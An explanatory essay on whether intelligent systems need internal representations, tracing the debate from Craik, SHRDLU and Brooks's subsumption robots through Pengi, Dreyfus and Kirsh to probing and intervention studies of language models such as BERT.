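# Does intelligence need representation? From Brooks's robots to language models

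## What does it mean for a system to represent the world?

In philosophy and the sciences of mind, a representation is an internal state that carries information about something and that a system uses because it carries that information. A memory of where the keys are is an example. Since the 1980s, researchers in robotics, artificial intelligence (AI) and philosophy have argued over whether an intelligent system needs such states. Language models, the neural networks behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, have revived the argument. People now disagree about whether these networks contain a model of the world that text describes or only a record of which words tend to follow which. Part of the trouble is the vocabulary. In *What Does it Mean for a Neural Network to Learn a "World Model"?*, Li, Viégas and Wattenberg (2025) recall heated conversations in which it was unclear what people were arguing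 about.

### The small-scale model

The modern idea of an inner model is usually traced to the Scottish psychologist Kenneth Craik. *The Nature of Explanation* (Craik, 1943) divides prediction into three steps. A person translates an outside process into words, numbers or other symbols, reasons from those symbols to new ones, and translates the result back into an outside process, for instance by building a bridge from the calculations. Machines of Craik's day already did something similar. Lord Kelvin's tide predictor, a set of pulleys on levers, looks nothing like the sea, but it adds oscillations of different frequencies to produce a curve that rises and falls as the tide does. Craik called such a device a model because its "relation-structure" is similar to that of the process it imitates, meaning only that it works in the same way in the respects that matter at the moment.

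Models are useful because mistakes made in them do little harm. An engineer, for example, can run an imaginary train over an imaginary bridge. Craik hypothesized that nervous systems also use models. An animal with a "small-scale model" of outside reality and of its own possible actions in its head could try out alternatives, choose the best and react to situations before they arose. He added that every working model is an analogy and must break down somewhere.

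Early AI researchers turned this hypothesis into a design called sense-plan-act. A program uses sensor readings to update a symbolic description of its surroundings, searches that description for a series of actions that would reach the goal, and then acts. The showpiece for the modelling and planning steps was SHRDLU, a program Terry Winograd wrote at MIT. Winograd (1971), in *Procedures as a Representation for Data in a Computer Program*, gave it a detailed model of the knowledge a simple robot with one hand and one eye would need. A person typed ordinary English, and SHRDLU moved toy blocks around a table, answered questions about the scene, and asked for clarification when it could not resolve a sentence. It also had a simple model of its own workings and could discuss its plans as well as carry them out.

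However, the table, like the arm and the rest of its surroundings, was simulated by a computer, as Sarah Lawrence College's *SHRDLU the Robot* explains. SHRDLU never had to work out from a camera image where the blocks were, and nobody could knock one over while it was planning, so its description always matched the simulated world. Hand-built models like this did not scale up to more realistic settings, according to Quanta Magazine's *‘World Models,’ an Old Idea in AI, Mount a Comeback*, and by the late 1980s the roboticist Rodney Brooks had given up on them completely.

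### Five senses of "representation"

People use the word for at least five different things, and a thermostat and a street map show how far apart these are.

The weakest is covariation. An old-fashioned thermostat contains a strip of two metals that bends as the room cools, so the strip's shape carries information about the temperature, much as smoke carries information about fire. The usual measure is mutual information:

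I(X, Y) = H(X) − H(X|Y)

Here H(X), the entropy of X, is the average surprise in finding out the value of X, and H(X|Y) is the average surprise left once Y is known. If a room is cold half the time and warm half the time, H(X) is one bit. The mutual information is also one bit if the shape of the strip always shows whether the room is cold or warm, since no surprise is left, and it is zero if shape and temperature are independent. A street map also passes this test, since its lines vary with the layout of the city, but nearly everything else passes too. Yetman (2025), in *Representation in large language models*, points out that a map of Toronto also carries information about the type of ink available at the factory that printed it, but it is not a map of the ink.

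The missing element is use. On Yetman's account, a state represents a feature if it carries information about the feature, the system can exploit that information, doing so enables robust behaviour towards the feature (behaviour that survives small changes in circumstances), and the state plays a causal part in the mechanism behind that behaviour. Yetman considers these four conditions jointly sufficient but leaves open whether they are necessary. A map that is useful only for soaking up spilled milk does not meet them. A map that someone navigates by does, even if the person holds it the wrong way round and reliably gets lost. Yetman requires robust behaviour rather than success to allow for such cases. The thermostat seems to meet the conditions too, because its bending strip closes the circuit that lights the furnace. If the same strip were screwed to a bare wall, it would still covary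 with the temperature but would represent nothing.

Some philosophers think this still counts too many things as representations. William Ramsey has argued that detectors such as the strip are just links in a causal chain, and that calling them representations adds nothing to the explanation. He has a similar complaint about machine learning, where researchers call almost any state between a network's input and its output a representation.

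One response is to require that a representation mirror the structure of what it represents, as a street map mirrors the distances and junctions in a city. Gładziejewski and Miłkowski (2017), in *Structural representations*, add that the likeness counts only if the system exploits it. Their test is whether changing how closely the map resembles the city changes how well its user navigates. A closer resemblance should help, though only up to a point, since a map showing every paving stone would be useless. Their example from biology is the rat's hippocampus, a brain region where certain cells fire when the animal is in certain places. The tendency of these cells to fire together mirrors the distances between the places, and the rat can use this inner map to find food in a maze without landmarks.

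The thermostat is an awkward case because the curvatures of its strip come in the same order as the temperatures, so the strip mirrors temperature along a single dimension. A thermostat with one fixed setting uses only one point in that order, while one with a dial uses the whole order. Gładziejewski and Miłkowski would still separate detectors from maps. They hold that a detector merely reacts, whereas a structural representation involves control that starts inside the system. Artiga (2026) finds several different notions under the label "structural representation" and thinks it unclear whether any of them can serve the purposes philosophers have for it.

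A symbolic representation has parts that rules can recombine, as words recombine in a sentence. Anyone who can understand "Jerry loves Paul" can also understand "Paul loves Jerry". Millière and Buckner (2026) use this example in *The Philosophy of Language Models* to explain why many philosophers have thought that the mind must work with something like sentences. SHRDLU's knowledge of its blocks was symbolic, and so is a list of written directions. The street map is mostly not symbolic, though the names printed on it are. The thermostat's strip isn't symbolic either, because it has no separate parts that stand for "room" and "cold". Neural networks spread their information over many units and have no built-in machinery for handling separate symbols, but whether they can learn to do the equivalent is still debated.

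Finally, a predictive model represents what would follow from each possible action. A street map only records how the streets lie, but a person can trace a route on it before setting out, and the map and the tracing together predict where each turn would lead. Craik had this kind of model in mind. The thermostat has no state that stands for how warm the room would be in twenty minutes if the furnace came on now. A heating controller that calculates how early to start so that the house is warm by seven does have such a state.

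The phrase "world model" straddles these senses. For Millière and Buckner the minimal version is a structure that mirrors the entities, relations or processes in a system's environment and on which the system's success depends. Li and colleagues settle for a state representation, a record of how things are now, and leave the effects of actions aside. They imagine a network that steers a robot vacuum cleaner. Camera images come in, motor commands go out, and somewhere in between the network's internal state fixes the robot's position on a floor plan. In symbols, let W be the world, α the camera, f₁ the first part of the network's computation and M the floor plan. The network contains the model M if there are two functions, φ from the world to M and g from the network's internal state to M, such that

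φ = g ∘ f₁ ∘ α

In words, reading the robot's position off the network gives the same answer as looking at the room. Both functions have to be simple, because with a complicated enough g one could "read" almost anything off almost any state. The model also counts as learned only if no equally simple function can read the position off the raw camera image. A system can behave well without meeting this definition. For example, a program could predict every position in tic-tac-toe by looking up the moves so far in a long table, and Li and colleagues see no use in calling that a model of the game.

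### How a representation can be wrong

A street map is wrong if it shows a bridge that the city has since pulled down. Many philosophers regard this capacity for error as essential to representation. Covariation cannot supply it, because the information covariation provides is never false. In the philosopher Fred Dretske's strict sense of the term, a state carries the information that something is so only if it is so, as Goldstein and Levinstein (2024) note in *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?*

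The standard example is a frog. Jerome Lettvin and his colleagues at MIT wrote in 1959 that a frog will starve surrounded by food that does not move, and will leap at any moving thing the size of an insect (quoted in Heeger, 2003, *Perception Lecture Notes*). Suppose that flies usually set off the relevant state in the frog's visual system, but bees sometimes do. We would naturally say that the frog mistakes the bee for a fly. But if a state simply represents whatever causes it, this state represents *fly or bee*, and the frog that snaps at a bee has made no mistake. The same reasoning rules out every other error, because anything that sets off the state becomes part of what it represents. Philosophers call this the disjunction problem.

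Most attempts to explain misrepresentation appeal to function. A heart has the function of pumping blood, even when it is failing. Dretske proposed that a state represents what it has the function of indicating, so it can misrepresent when it fails to perform that function. Functions can come from natural selection, from learning or, for artefacts, from a designer's intentions. The thermostat's strip has the function of tracking the room's temperature, so if a candle burning underneath heats it, the strip misrepresents the room as warm and the furnace stays off even though the house is freezing.

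It is hard to say exactly what the function is. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Teleological Theories of Mental Content* (2004) describes a dispute about what the frog's state means. Ruth Millikan holds that it means *frog food*, because the frog's ancestors benefited from snapping only when there was food in front of them. Karen Neander holds that it means something *small, dark and moving*, because the frog's eyes and brain cannot respond to nutritional value as such. If the frog snaps at a small dark bead flicked past it, Millikan would say it is mistaken, while Neander would say it is right. Others think there is no fact of the matter in so simple an animal. Another objection is that function depends on history. If a freak collision of particles produced an exact duplicate of a living man, the duplicate would behave just as he does, yet on most of these theories nothing in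 its head would be about anything. A neural network's history is at least easy to find, because training keeps whatever internal states help the network do its task.

### Looking inside a language model

A language model is a neural network that learns to predict text. The text enters as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. The network turns each token into a list of numbers and passes these lists through a series of layers. In each layer, an operation called attention mixes information from other tokens into each list, giving more weight to relevant ones, so that the numbers for "it" can reflect which noun "it" refers to. After the last layer, the network assigns a probability to every possible next token. After "To be or not to", the highest probability should go to "be". To write a passage, the model repeatedly adds a likely token and runs again on the longer text.

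Developers train the model by comparing these predictions with real text and adjusting the network's weights, the strengths of its internal connections, to reduce the error. They repeat this on up to trillions of words, then usually train the model further on sample conversations and human rankings of its answers. The weights stay fixed while the finished model processes an input, but its activations, the numbers it computes along the way, differ for each input. No programmer decided what the activations should stand for, so researchers have to find out by experiment.

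In the sentence "The boy that holds the keys goes to the movies," the verb has to agree with "boy", although the plural "keys" is nearer. *Under the Hood* (Giulianelli, Harding and colleagues, 2018) explains that a model must detect whether the subject is singular or plural, store that information over the words in between, and match the right noun to the right verb. Does a state inside the network represent the subject's number?

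Lasri, Pimentel and colleagues (2022), in *Probing for the Usage of Grammatical Number*, looked for a representation of whether a word is singular or plural in BERT, an older model that fills in blanked-out words instead of continuing a text. BERT has 12 layers, each with 768 activations per token. The researchers first trained a probe, a small classifier that reads a given fact off the activations. Theirs took a weighted sum of the 768 activations and converted it into a probability that the word was singular. For nouns and visible verbs, the probe removed nearly all uncertainty in every layer. For blanked-out verbs, there was nothing to read at first, and the information built up over roughly the first seven layers as BERT drew it from the rest of the sentence.

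A probe tests whether a network contains information, but representation also requires that the network use it. Belinkov (2021) warns in *Probing Classifiers* that it is far from obvious what we can infer from a successful probe. A powerful probe may work out the answer by itself, and even a simple one may pick up information that the network never uses.

To test for use, researchers intervene: they change the activations and watch what happens to the output. The weights of the probe, written θ, pick out a direction in the 768-dimensional space of activations. Lasri and colleagues removed from each activation r the part that lies along this direction,

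r′ = r − θ(θ·r)/‖θ‖²

then trained a new probe on what was left, removed its direction too, and went on until no probe of this simple kind could find the number. BERT then made more agreement errors, and the losses in accuracy matched the losses of information. The damage was specific. Erasing the directions that encode number in verbs did no harm when the researchers applied it to the noun, because BERT encodes number differently for the two. It also mattered where they did it: erasure at the noun hurt only up to the eighth layer, and erasure at the verb only after the ninth, by which time the information had moved across.

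Millière and Buckner describe how to extend the method to errors. Suppose a model produces a plural verb after a singular subject. If the probe decodes "plural" from the activations, and shifting them towards "singular" makes the model produce the right verb, there is good reason to think the model had misrepresented the subject. But the experiment alone cannot show that "singular" was the correct value for that state. That requires the argument from function, which training plausibly supplies, since a state that tracks the subject's number helps the model predict the verb.

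Researchers have used the same two tools to look for facts about the world a text describes, as well as facts about the text itself, such as grammatical number. They began with simple facts, such as the positions on the game board in Othello-GPT, a network that learned from lists of moves.

### The old question and the new one

The question in the 1980s was whether a system must hold a symbolic model of its surroundings, and use it to predict the results of its actions, in order to act intelligently. The sense-plan-act design relied on the assumption that it must. Someone who rejected that assumption could still accept that a robot's sensor readings covary with the world, or even that some of its inner states carry information that it uses.

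Whether language models represent the world is an empirical question. Training on text may have given them an internal structure that mirrors the world and guides what they write. This structure could be a record of how things stand or a full predictive model. Alternatively, the models may rely on surface statistics, having learned which words tend to follow which without tracking what the words are about.

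Finding out whether a network has a world model would not necessarily settle whether intelligence needs one. A highly capable network with no world model at all would be strong evidence that intelligence can do without one. Finding a world model in a capable network would be weaker evidence that intelligence needs one, because the network might have performed just as well without it.

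## Why did Brooks argue that intelligence does not need representation?

When Rodney Brooks began building mobile robots at MIT in late 1984, the best-known robots in the field all followed the sense-plan-act design. In *Intelligence Without Reason* (1991), Brooks describes three of them: Shakey at the research institute SRI, the Cart at Stanford and Hilare in Toulouse. Each planned its path entirely within a two- or three-dimensional model. They ran on large off-board computers, in places that researchers had partly arranged for them and where almost nothing moved. Even with these advantages they were very slow, and much of the computing time went into perception and building the model. During Shakey's trials, an accomplice would secretly move a block, but usually only once in a run of many hours. Shadows moving with the sun were enough to confuse the Cart's estimate of its own position.

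To Brooks, animals seemed to manage without the complex symbolic mathematics that roboticists were using. In a 1997 interview quoted in *Intelligence without Representation: A Historical Perspective* (2020), he pointed out that an insect flies and navigates with about a hundred thousand neurons. He thought it could not possibly be doing that kind of mathematics.

Brooks set out his alternative in *Intelligence without representation*, which he wrote in 1987 and published in 1991. He concluded from robots that moved around offices without hitting people that, in very simple intelligence, explicit representations and models of the world get in the way, and a robot does better to use the world as its own model. He also proposed what he called a radical hypothesis, that representation is "the wrong unit of abstraction" for building "the bulkiest parts of intelligent systems". This is a much stronger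 claim, because it covers most of what goes on in any intelligent animal or person. Nobody had built a machine that could confirm it.

The phrase "bulkiest parts" leaves open that some smaller part, perhaps the part that does algebra, needs representations. Some colleagues suspected that Brooks privately believed this and was exaggerating to pull people in the right direction. He denied it in *Intelligence Without Reason*, writing that his approach could eventually explain all intelligence, including human intelligence. But he admitted in the same paper that researchers could not yet show that any design was necessary, only that some design was sufficient. For example, a robot that avoids people without a central model shows that avoiding people doesn't require one, but chess or conversation still might.

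### How Allen worked

Brooks's design, the subsumption architecture, consists of layers that each connect sensors to motors. The engineer adds layers one at a time without changing the earlier ones, so there is a complete working robot at every stage. Each layer is a network of finite state machines, simple devices that switch between a few states when a message arrives or a timer runs out. The messages are just small numbers. Brooks's first robot, Allen, had three layers: avoid, wander and explore.

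The avoid layer used a ring of twelve sonars, which measured the distance to the nearest object in twelve directions every second. It treated each echo as a force pushing the robot away, and the force weakened with the square of the distance. If dᵢ is the distance that sonar i measures, and uᵢ is an arrow of length one pointing in that sonar's direction, the total push is

F = −Σ uᵢ/dᵢ²

A person half a metre away therefore pushed sixteen times as hard as a wall two metres away. When the combined push exceeded a threshold, Allen turned in that direction and drove off. A separate reflex stopped the robot if it was moving forward and something was right in front of it. Brooks (1990) recalls in *Elephants Don't Play Chess* that, with only this layer running, Allen would sit in the middle of a room until someone approached and then scurry away.

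The wander layer picked a random heading about every ten seconds. It added a pull toward this heading to the push from the obstacles, and sent the result to the motors in place of the avoid layer's own command. Brooks called this kind of replacement "suppression". The upper layer taps into a wire in the lower one. When it sends a message, it blocks the wire's original traffic for a short time, and its own message goes through as if it had come from the usual source. A related mechanism, inhibition, blocks the traffic without replacing it. In Allen, the designer had to fix how long each takeover lasted. In Brooks's later robots, a takeover lasted two clock ticks, usually less than a tenth of a second, so the upper layer had to keep sending messages to stay in control.

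The explore layer looked for distant open space and tried to reach it. It replaced the random heading with its own, which the robot still combined with the push from obstacles. It also tracked how far the wheels had actually carried the robot.

Suppose a person steps in front of Allen as it crosses a room. The next sonar reading shows shorter distances ahead, and the push from that direction increases sharply. If the person is directly ahead, the reflex stops the robot and the push turns it away. If the person is off to one side, the push and the desired heading combine into a path that curves around them. The explore layer receives no information about the person. The wheel measurements show that Allen has strayed from the intended path, so the layer sends corrected headings until the robot is back on course. A sense-plan-act robot would have to detect the person, add them to its model and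 plan the route again.

Allen had representations in the ordinary sense, since it used the information in its internal states. Brooks himself described the repulsive forces as Allen's "internal representation", and the explore layer had to store a goal and a running record of the robot's movements. But Allen had no symbol for a person or a wall, and no central place that combined its information.

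### Partial models

Critics nevertheless thought Brooks was ruling out representation altogether, and in *Intelligence Without Reason* he called this criticism invalid. He rejected the representation schemes of traditional AI and any explicit representation of goals, but he had no objection to partial models of the world that hold only what a particular layer needs. His example was Toto, a robot by his student Maja Matarić, which mapped an office. Each landmark had its own small circuit, linked to the circuits for neighbouring landmarks. These circuits tracked the robot's position partly by comparing what it detected with what they had predicted. To send Toto somewhere, another layer excited the circuit for that place, and the excitation spread through the links.

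Toto's map is clearly a world model. It mirrors the layout of the office, guides the robot through it and makes some predictions. So after this clarification Brooks was mostly objecting to a particular kind of representation, in which symbols for objects sit in a central store and a separate reasoning program can search and rearrange them. That claim is still interesting, since most AI systems of the time worked this way, but it is much weaker than the title of his more famous paper, "Intelligence without representation", suggests.

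### The arguments, tested

Brooks first objected that AI researchers did the abstraction themselves instead of leaving it to their programs. A program of the period might describe a chair with two facts, that a person can sit on it and that a person can stand on it. This is enough to solve a puzzle in which a hungry person has to reach bananas hanging from the ceiling. But the program never has to find the chair in a camera image or work out which of its many properties matter. The researcher has already done that, so the program has little left to do except search through combinations. The right description also depends on the task. Brooks notes that deciding whether the bananas are rotten requires quite different facts about them.

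This is a good argument against programs like SHRDLU, which started with a perfect description of its blocks, but it is much weaker against a machine that learns its own descriptions from raw data. Brooks also did plenty of abstracting for Allen. He decided that Allen needed to detect distances but not colours, and he chose how close a person had to come before the robot moved away.

He also worried that if every action depends on one central model, a single mistake in it can bring down the whole system, as happened to the Cart when shadows moved. In a layered robot, the lower layers keep working when a higher one fails. Brooks thought human brains were decentralized too, and in *Intelligence Without Reason* he cites a patient known as TOB, whom the neuropsychologists McCarthy and Warrington studied. When they showed TOB a picture of a dolphin, he could talk about its habitat and its role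 in the US military, but when they asked him in words what a dolphin was, he thought it was a fish or a bird. If all his knowledge of dolphins had been stored in one place, he should have been able to reach it from either the picture or the word.

TOB's case suggests that the brain stores information in several places, which is an argument against a central model but not against representation itself. Decentralization also has drawbacks. Brooks listed as an unsolved problem how to combine information from several senses when a robot needs to. Allen's three layers also relied on the same ring of sonars, so a sonar failure could affect all of them.

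His best-known argument is that sensing often works better than remembering. The world is "its own best model", he wrote, because it is always up to date and contains every detail, so a robot only has to sense it in the right way and often enough. This is surely right when things change quickly and the relevant ones are within range. A stored position for a walking person is out of date almost at once. But a robot's readings also go out of date, and someone walking briskly covers more than a metre between two of Allen's sonar readings. The larger difficulty is that people think about many things they can't sense at the time, such as a shop on the other side of town or what will happen if the rent goes up. David Kirsh built his reply to Brooks around such cases. Allen already faced a small version of this problem. Its sonars could not measure how far it had strayed from its route, so the explore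 layer had to keep a record.

Brooks's most ambitious argument comes from evolution. By his dates, single cells appeared 3.5 billion years ago, fish 550 million, insects 450 million and mammals 250 million. Humans arrived in roughly their present form 2.5 million years ago and have had writing for less than 5,000 years. Brooks inferred that the hard part, which took most of that time to evolve, is moving around in a changing environment and sensing it well enough to survive and reproduce. He concluded that language, expert knowledge and reason must be "pretty simple" once a creature can do that.

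The inference relies on the questionable assumption that abilities that took longer to evolve are harder to produce. Nearly three of the 3.5 billion years had passed before the first fish, so most of the time went into things like photosynthesis and the machinery of cells. Language may also have come last because it is hard and needs an unlikely combination of circumstances. Most lineages with excellent eyes and legs have never developed it. Brooks himself considers the possibility that progress sped up because symbols had evolved, in which case AI researchers could skip the early stages and start with symbols. He replies that robots using symbols performed worse than his. But the comparison only covered moving around, which his robots were built to do, so it is weak evidence of how hard it would be to add language or reasoning.

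Others who shared his outlook were more cautious about this step. David Chapman and Philip Agre, two MIT students, thought that abstract reasoning emerges from concrete activity. In a passage reproduced on Chapman's website Meaningness, they asked how, even in principle, a mechanism for simple action could give rise to abstract thought, and they didn't claim to know. If the answer is complicated, Brooks's phrase "pretty simple" is wrong, even if everything else he said about evolution is right.

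### The bee that is chasing me

Agre and Chapman also built Pengi, the best-known program in this tradition. In their paper *Pengi* (1987), they accept that people often make and follow plans, but hold that beneath any planning a person is continually deciding what to do now. The program plays a video game in which a penguin moves among ice cubes while bees hunt it. A bee can kill the penguin by stinging it or by kicking an ice cube into it. The penguin can fight back only by kicking ice cubes at the bees.

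Pengi keeps track of objects by their roles, such as *the bee I am attacking* or *the ice cube I am kicking*. Agre (1988), in *The Dynamic Structure of Everyday Life*, calls these deictic representations, which pick things out by their relation to the agent and their part in what it is doing. A conventional program would name every object, such as BEE-34 or ICE-CUBE-61, keep a list of their positions and plan its moves from the list. If Pengi switches from one bee to another, the new bee takes over the role and the same circuits respond to it. Pengi therefore needs no general rule about bees, and no step to match a particular bee to such a rule. That made it possible to build its decision-making part entirely from logic gates, with no memory.

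Pengi played rather well, winning occasionally and doing slightly better than Agre. Its best trick was for cases where no ice cube was in line with a bee. Pengi would kick one cube so that it stopped against another, in line with the bee, then go round behind the first cube and kick it again. To predict where a moving cube would stop, Pengi's visual system put a marker on the cube, scanned along its direction of travel and put a second marker on the first thing in the way. Pengi made this prediction without a stored model. Craik's engineer imagined both the bridge and the train, whereas Pengi simulated only the cube's motion and used the actual screen for its surroundings.

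Deictic representation has drawbacks, and Agre gives an example from his own life. He was reading a newspaper outside a café when the wind got up, so he put his coffee mug on the paper to hold it down. Later he lifted the mug to drink and the paper started to blow away. The mug had two roles, *the cup I am drinking from* and *the thing holding down my newspaper*, and he had failed to register that the same object filled both. A list with one entry per object makes that connection easier to make.

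Pengi's markers are also a kind of memory. In *Penguins Can Make Cake*, Chapman (1989) says it is a mistake to call the program reactive, because its visual system stores information, so it can respond differently to the same input. He was replying to Matthew Ginsberg, who had argued that a program with a ready response to every possible situation would have to be impossibly large. Chapman's counterexample was Blockhead, which builds a copy of a stack of lettered blocks spelling "fruitcake". His demonstration had 45 blocks, with about 10⁵⁶ possible arrangements, but the central circuit had only 152 gates. Blockhead marks the block it has to copy, finds another with the same letter, moves anything on top of that block to the table without needing to identify it, and puts the matching block in place.

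That large saving supports Chapman's view that representation mostly gets in the way of concrete activity. But Blockhead's visual system read the positions of the blocks directly from the simulation's data instead of from an image. Brooks had objected to this practice because it leaves the difficult part of seeing to the programmer. Pengi also had an easier task than a robot because it could always see the entire board. Agre acknowledges this, and Chapman adds that Pengi did not improve with practice and that people need plans for many tasks.

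### Dreyfus and the problem of relevance

The philosopher Hubert Dreyfus had been attacking symbolic AI since the 1960s, drawing on Martin Heidegger and Maurice Merleau-Ponty, who had both written about everyday skilled action. In *Why Heideggerian AI Failed*, Dreyfus (2007) argues that the real difficulty was determining which facts are relevant, not storing enough of them. One version of this difficulty is the frame problem, which is how a program can determine, when something in the world changes, which of its stored facts still hold and which it has to update. Marvin Minsky, then head of MIT's AI laboratory, suggested organizing facts by typical situations, such as a birthday party. Dreyfus replied that the program would first have to recognize that it was at a birthday party, which would require another description with its own relevant facts, and so on forever.

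He thought people avoid the regress because they don't normally act on descriptions. Someone leaving a room goes out without thinking about the door as a door. On this view, when people get to know a city, the streets themselves start to look different, so that a certain corner now looks like the way home. They don't add facts to an inner model. Dreyfus had already written in 1972 that the meaningful objects around us are not a model in the mind or brain but "the world itself".

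Brooks's view sounds a lot like Heidegger's. Dreyfus gave a talk on Heidegger at the MIT laboratory in March 1986, the same year Brooks published his first criticisms of robots that plan with world models. Agre and Chapman's work grew partly out of the discussion after the talk. But Brooks denied that Heidegger had influenced him and said his approach was based purely on engineering.

Dreyfus criticized both Brooks's robot and Pengi. Brooks had said that his robot could handle the frame problem because it never consulted an internal description that might go out of date. Dreyfus objected that the robot avoids the problem only because its builder decided in advance which few features it would respond to. Pengi, too, follows a fixed rule when an ice cube is close, and it cannot learn that something new matters. This criticism seems right. Allen has no facts to update, but it also cannot discover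 that a person holding up a hand wants it to stop.

Dreyfus's argument is less decisive than he thought. The regress starts only if recognizing a birthday party always requires another explicit description. A neural network that has learned to recognize parties from examples doesn't need one, though it might still rely on internal states that carry information about parties. The argument does weaken the idea that programmers could write down everything in rules, including what is relevant.

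### What would count against Brooks?

Brooks said that whether he was right was an empirical question, and some of his statements were specific enough to check. He aimed to reach insect-level intelligence within two years, though it was unclear what would count as insect-level, since insects do many things besides walking without bumping into people. In 1990 he still considered it an open problem to get more than about a dozen behaviours to work together.

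He also insisted on testing robots in the world people live in. He warned that if the walls are matte and the only obstacles are coloured blocks, engineers will accidentally build a robot that depends on those conditions. His robots were supposed to work equally well when cleaners walked through, when someone moved the furniture and when the lighting changed. By 1991 Brooks admitted to having relaxed the rule a little, because his group had built an artificial lunar surface for testing small planetary rovers. Oren Etzioni (1993) questioned whether the rule required robots, arguing in *Intelligence without Robots* that an operating system or a database is also a real environment, and one in which experiments are much cheaper. If so, a program without a body could satisfy the rule. Brooks would not have accepted that, since he held that symbols have no meaning for an agent unless it continually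 perceives the world and participates in it.

If the evolutionary argument is right, perception and movement should be hard to build into machines, and once machines have them, language and expert reasoning should take comparatively little extra work. A machine that reasoned like an expert while robots still couldn't perceive and move as well as an insect would be a serious problem for this view. Brooks's defenders could reply that the machine's abilities came from people, who do have bodies, but they would then have to give up the idea that the machine itself must master perception and movement first.

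Brooks also distinguished his work from that of the connectionists, who were building early neural networks in the 1980s. *Making a Mind Versus Modeling the Brain* (Dreyfus and Dreyfus, 1988) opens by quoting the psychologists David Rumelhart and Donald Norman, who say that information is not stored anywhere in particular but "everywhere". According to Brooks, connectionists seemed to be hoping that such distributed representations would arise spontaneously in their networks. He did not share this hope, because he thought representations were unnecessary and existed only in the eye or mind of the observer. Researchers can test at least the second claim with probes and interventions. If both succeed on a network that nobody designed to represent anything, then the representations are in the network and not just in the observer's mind.

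## What did the defenders of representation reply?

In 1991, the journal *Artificial Intelligence* published Brooks's "Intelligence without representation" and, directly after it, Kirsh's reply, *Today the earwig, tomorrow man*. Kirsh (1991) took Brooks to be claiming that about 97% of human activity runs on the kind of control that people share with insects. He conceded a good deal before rejecting this claim.

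One of Kirsh's examples was the jigsaw puzzle. People doing a jigsaw don't have to think ahead, because placing one piece correctly never spoils the placement of another. Someone who can't tell which of five pieces belongs in a gap can try one and see where it doesn't match. An expert may spot the crucial corner without trying any. The hard part is knowing what to look for, and this takes very little reasoning. A robot might recognize doors in the same way, from a top right corner and a bottom left corner in the correct arrangement, as long as the robot stays upright and the doors are of a familiar kind. Kirsh called such behaviour "situation-determined" and thought AI researchers should find out how much of intelligence works like this.

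Kirsh also pointed out that Brooks's robots were full of wires carrying signals that covary with things in the world. If covariation is enough for representation, Brooks had already been using representations. Kirsh therefore moved the argument to concepts. Someone who has the concept *red* can pick out what red things have in common and can think of other things as red, including things that aren't. Concepts also let people judge that the person in the mirror is the person standing over there. Kirsh allowed that a creature might have concepts, and combine subjects with predicates systematically, even if nobody could find separate parts in its head that worked as symbols.

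### Where the situation runs out

Situation-determined behaviour works only if the senses supply enough cues and a move that looks good now won't cause disaster later. Kirsh listed five kinds of activity that don't meet these conditions. People have to predict how other agents will behave. They prepare for things they can't yet sense, such as tomorrow's dangers. They follow recipes and take advice, which they must translate into their own point of view. They solve problems, such as how many sheets of paper it takes to wrap a parcel. And they do creative things that nothing in front of them prompts, including much of their talking.

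Making tea for guests mixes these activities with simpler ones. Reflexes like Allen's might handle the pouring and stirring. But the host first has to work out how many cups and biscuits to bring, and whether the pile on the tray will stay balanced on the walk to the parlour.

The five activities don't all need concepts. Matarić's robot Toto used its map to travel to landmarks beyond the range of its sensors, so reaching a place out of sight requires a stored representation but not obviously a concept. Advice is a better case for Kirsh. If you hear that a friend has broken both legs, you expect to see someone on crutches, and you can recognize the friend from far away despite the strange gait. Because such a sentence could be about almost anyone and almost anything, no designer could wire in a response to every one.

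Brooks thought that looking things up in memory and reasoning about them takes too long for most actions. Kirsh replied that a speaker chooses among dozens of words in a few hundred milliseconds, so people can use concepts quickly. This example assumes that speaking involves concepts, which Kirsh thought was beyond doubt, although he called how this works a total mystery.

### Perception, learning and control

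Kirsh also argued that representations make tasks easier even in the areas where Brooks's robots did well. A creature retracing its steps has to recognize from behind a landmark that it first saw from the front, and a stored snapshot won't help, because it shows the wrong side. Many animals can go by scent, but people mostly can't. Similarly, a good grip depends on an object's shape, weight and texture, and a table listing the right grip for every combination would be enormous. It is simpler to calculate properties such as the centre of mass on the spot. These calculated properties are representations, but Kirsh did not count them as concepts, because they are useful only inside one stage of perception and the creature can't think with them.

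His argument about learning concerns a robot that picks up Coke cans by looking for a red streak and a shiny round surface. It will not work on coffee cups. Cans and cups are alike only under a more abstract description, as things of a certain width with sides a hand can close around. An engineer in Brooks's tradition would add new layers for cups and eventually redesign the whole grasping system around what cans and cups share. But then the engineer is doing the abstraction, which is what Brooks had complained about in traditional AI.

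On control, Kirsh imagined a household robot that fetches a midnight snack. The robot might open the refrigerator and choose according to its strongest drive at that moment. This works for hunger and thirst, but such a robot could never turn down a dreadful breakfast because a five-course lunch was coming. It would also have trouble recovering from failure. When a standard fix fails, a radio repairer can reason about how the set works and look for the cause, but a robot with no model of the radio can only try another of its few standard fixes or give up.

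These are good arguments that representations are useful, but weaker arguments that they are necessary. Several rest on Kirsh finding it hard to see how a creature could manage without representations, and he acknowledges that in some cases concepts only make the computation simpler. In the grasping argument, he also considers only two options, a giant table and an explicit calculation. A neural network that learns to grasp from examples is neither, although it might calculate something like the centre of mass internally.

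Kirsh had a better reply to Brooks's evolutionary argument. Brooks had inferred that reasoning must be simple because it evolved so recently. Kirsh suggested that it developed quickly because of language. Without words, it is hard even to draw someone's attention to the bluntness of a particular pin. Once people could store and pass on facts, rules and strategies, their abilities grew through culture, which changes much faster than genes do. If so, the recent appearance of reasoning is weak evidence that it is simple.

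### Were the robots symbolic after all?

Alonso Vera and his colleague Herbert Simon, one of the founders of AI, replied more boldly in *Situated Action* (1993) that situated robots and programs were already symbolic systems. They defined a symbol as a pattern that a system can compare with other patterns and that designates something, meaning that the system can use the pattern to get at the thing or act on it. The pattern can be anything physical, including the firing of a neuron, and doesn't have to be conscious or verbal.

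On this definition, Allen converts sonar echoes into symbols, processes them and sends symbols to its motors. Vera and Simon called Brooks's robots "very good examples of orthodox symbol systems". Pengi is also a symbol system on this definition. Agre and Chapman had distinguished Pengi's *the bee that is chasing me* from a conventional symbol because it could apply to different bees at different times. Vera and Simon replied that by this reasoning the ordinary words "this" and "she" would not be symbols.

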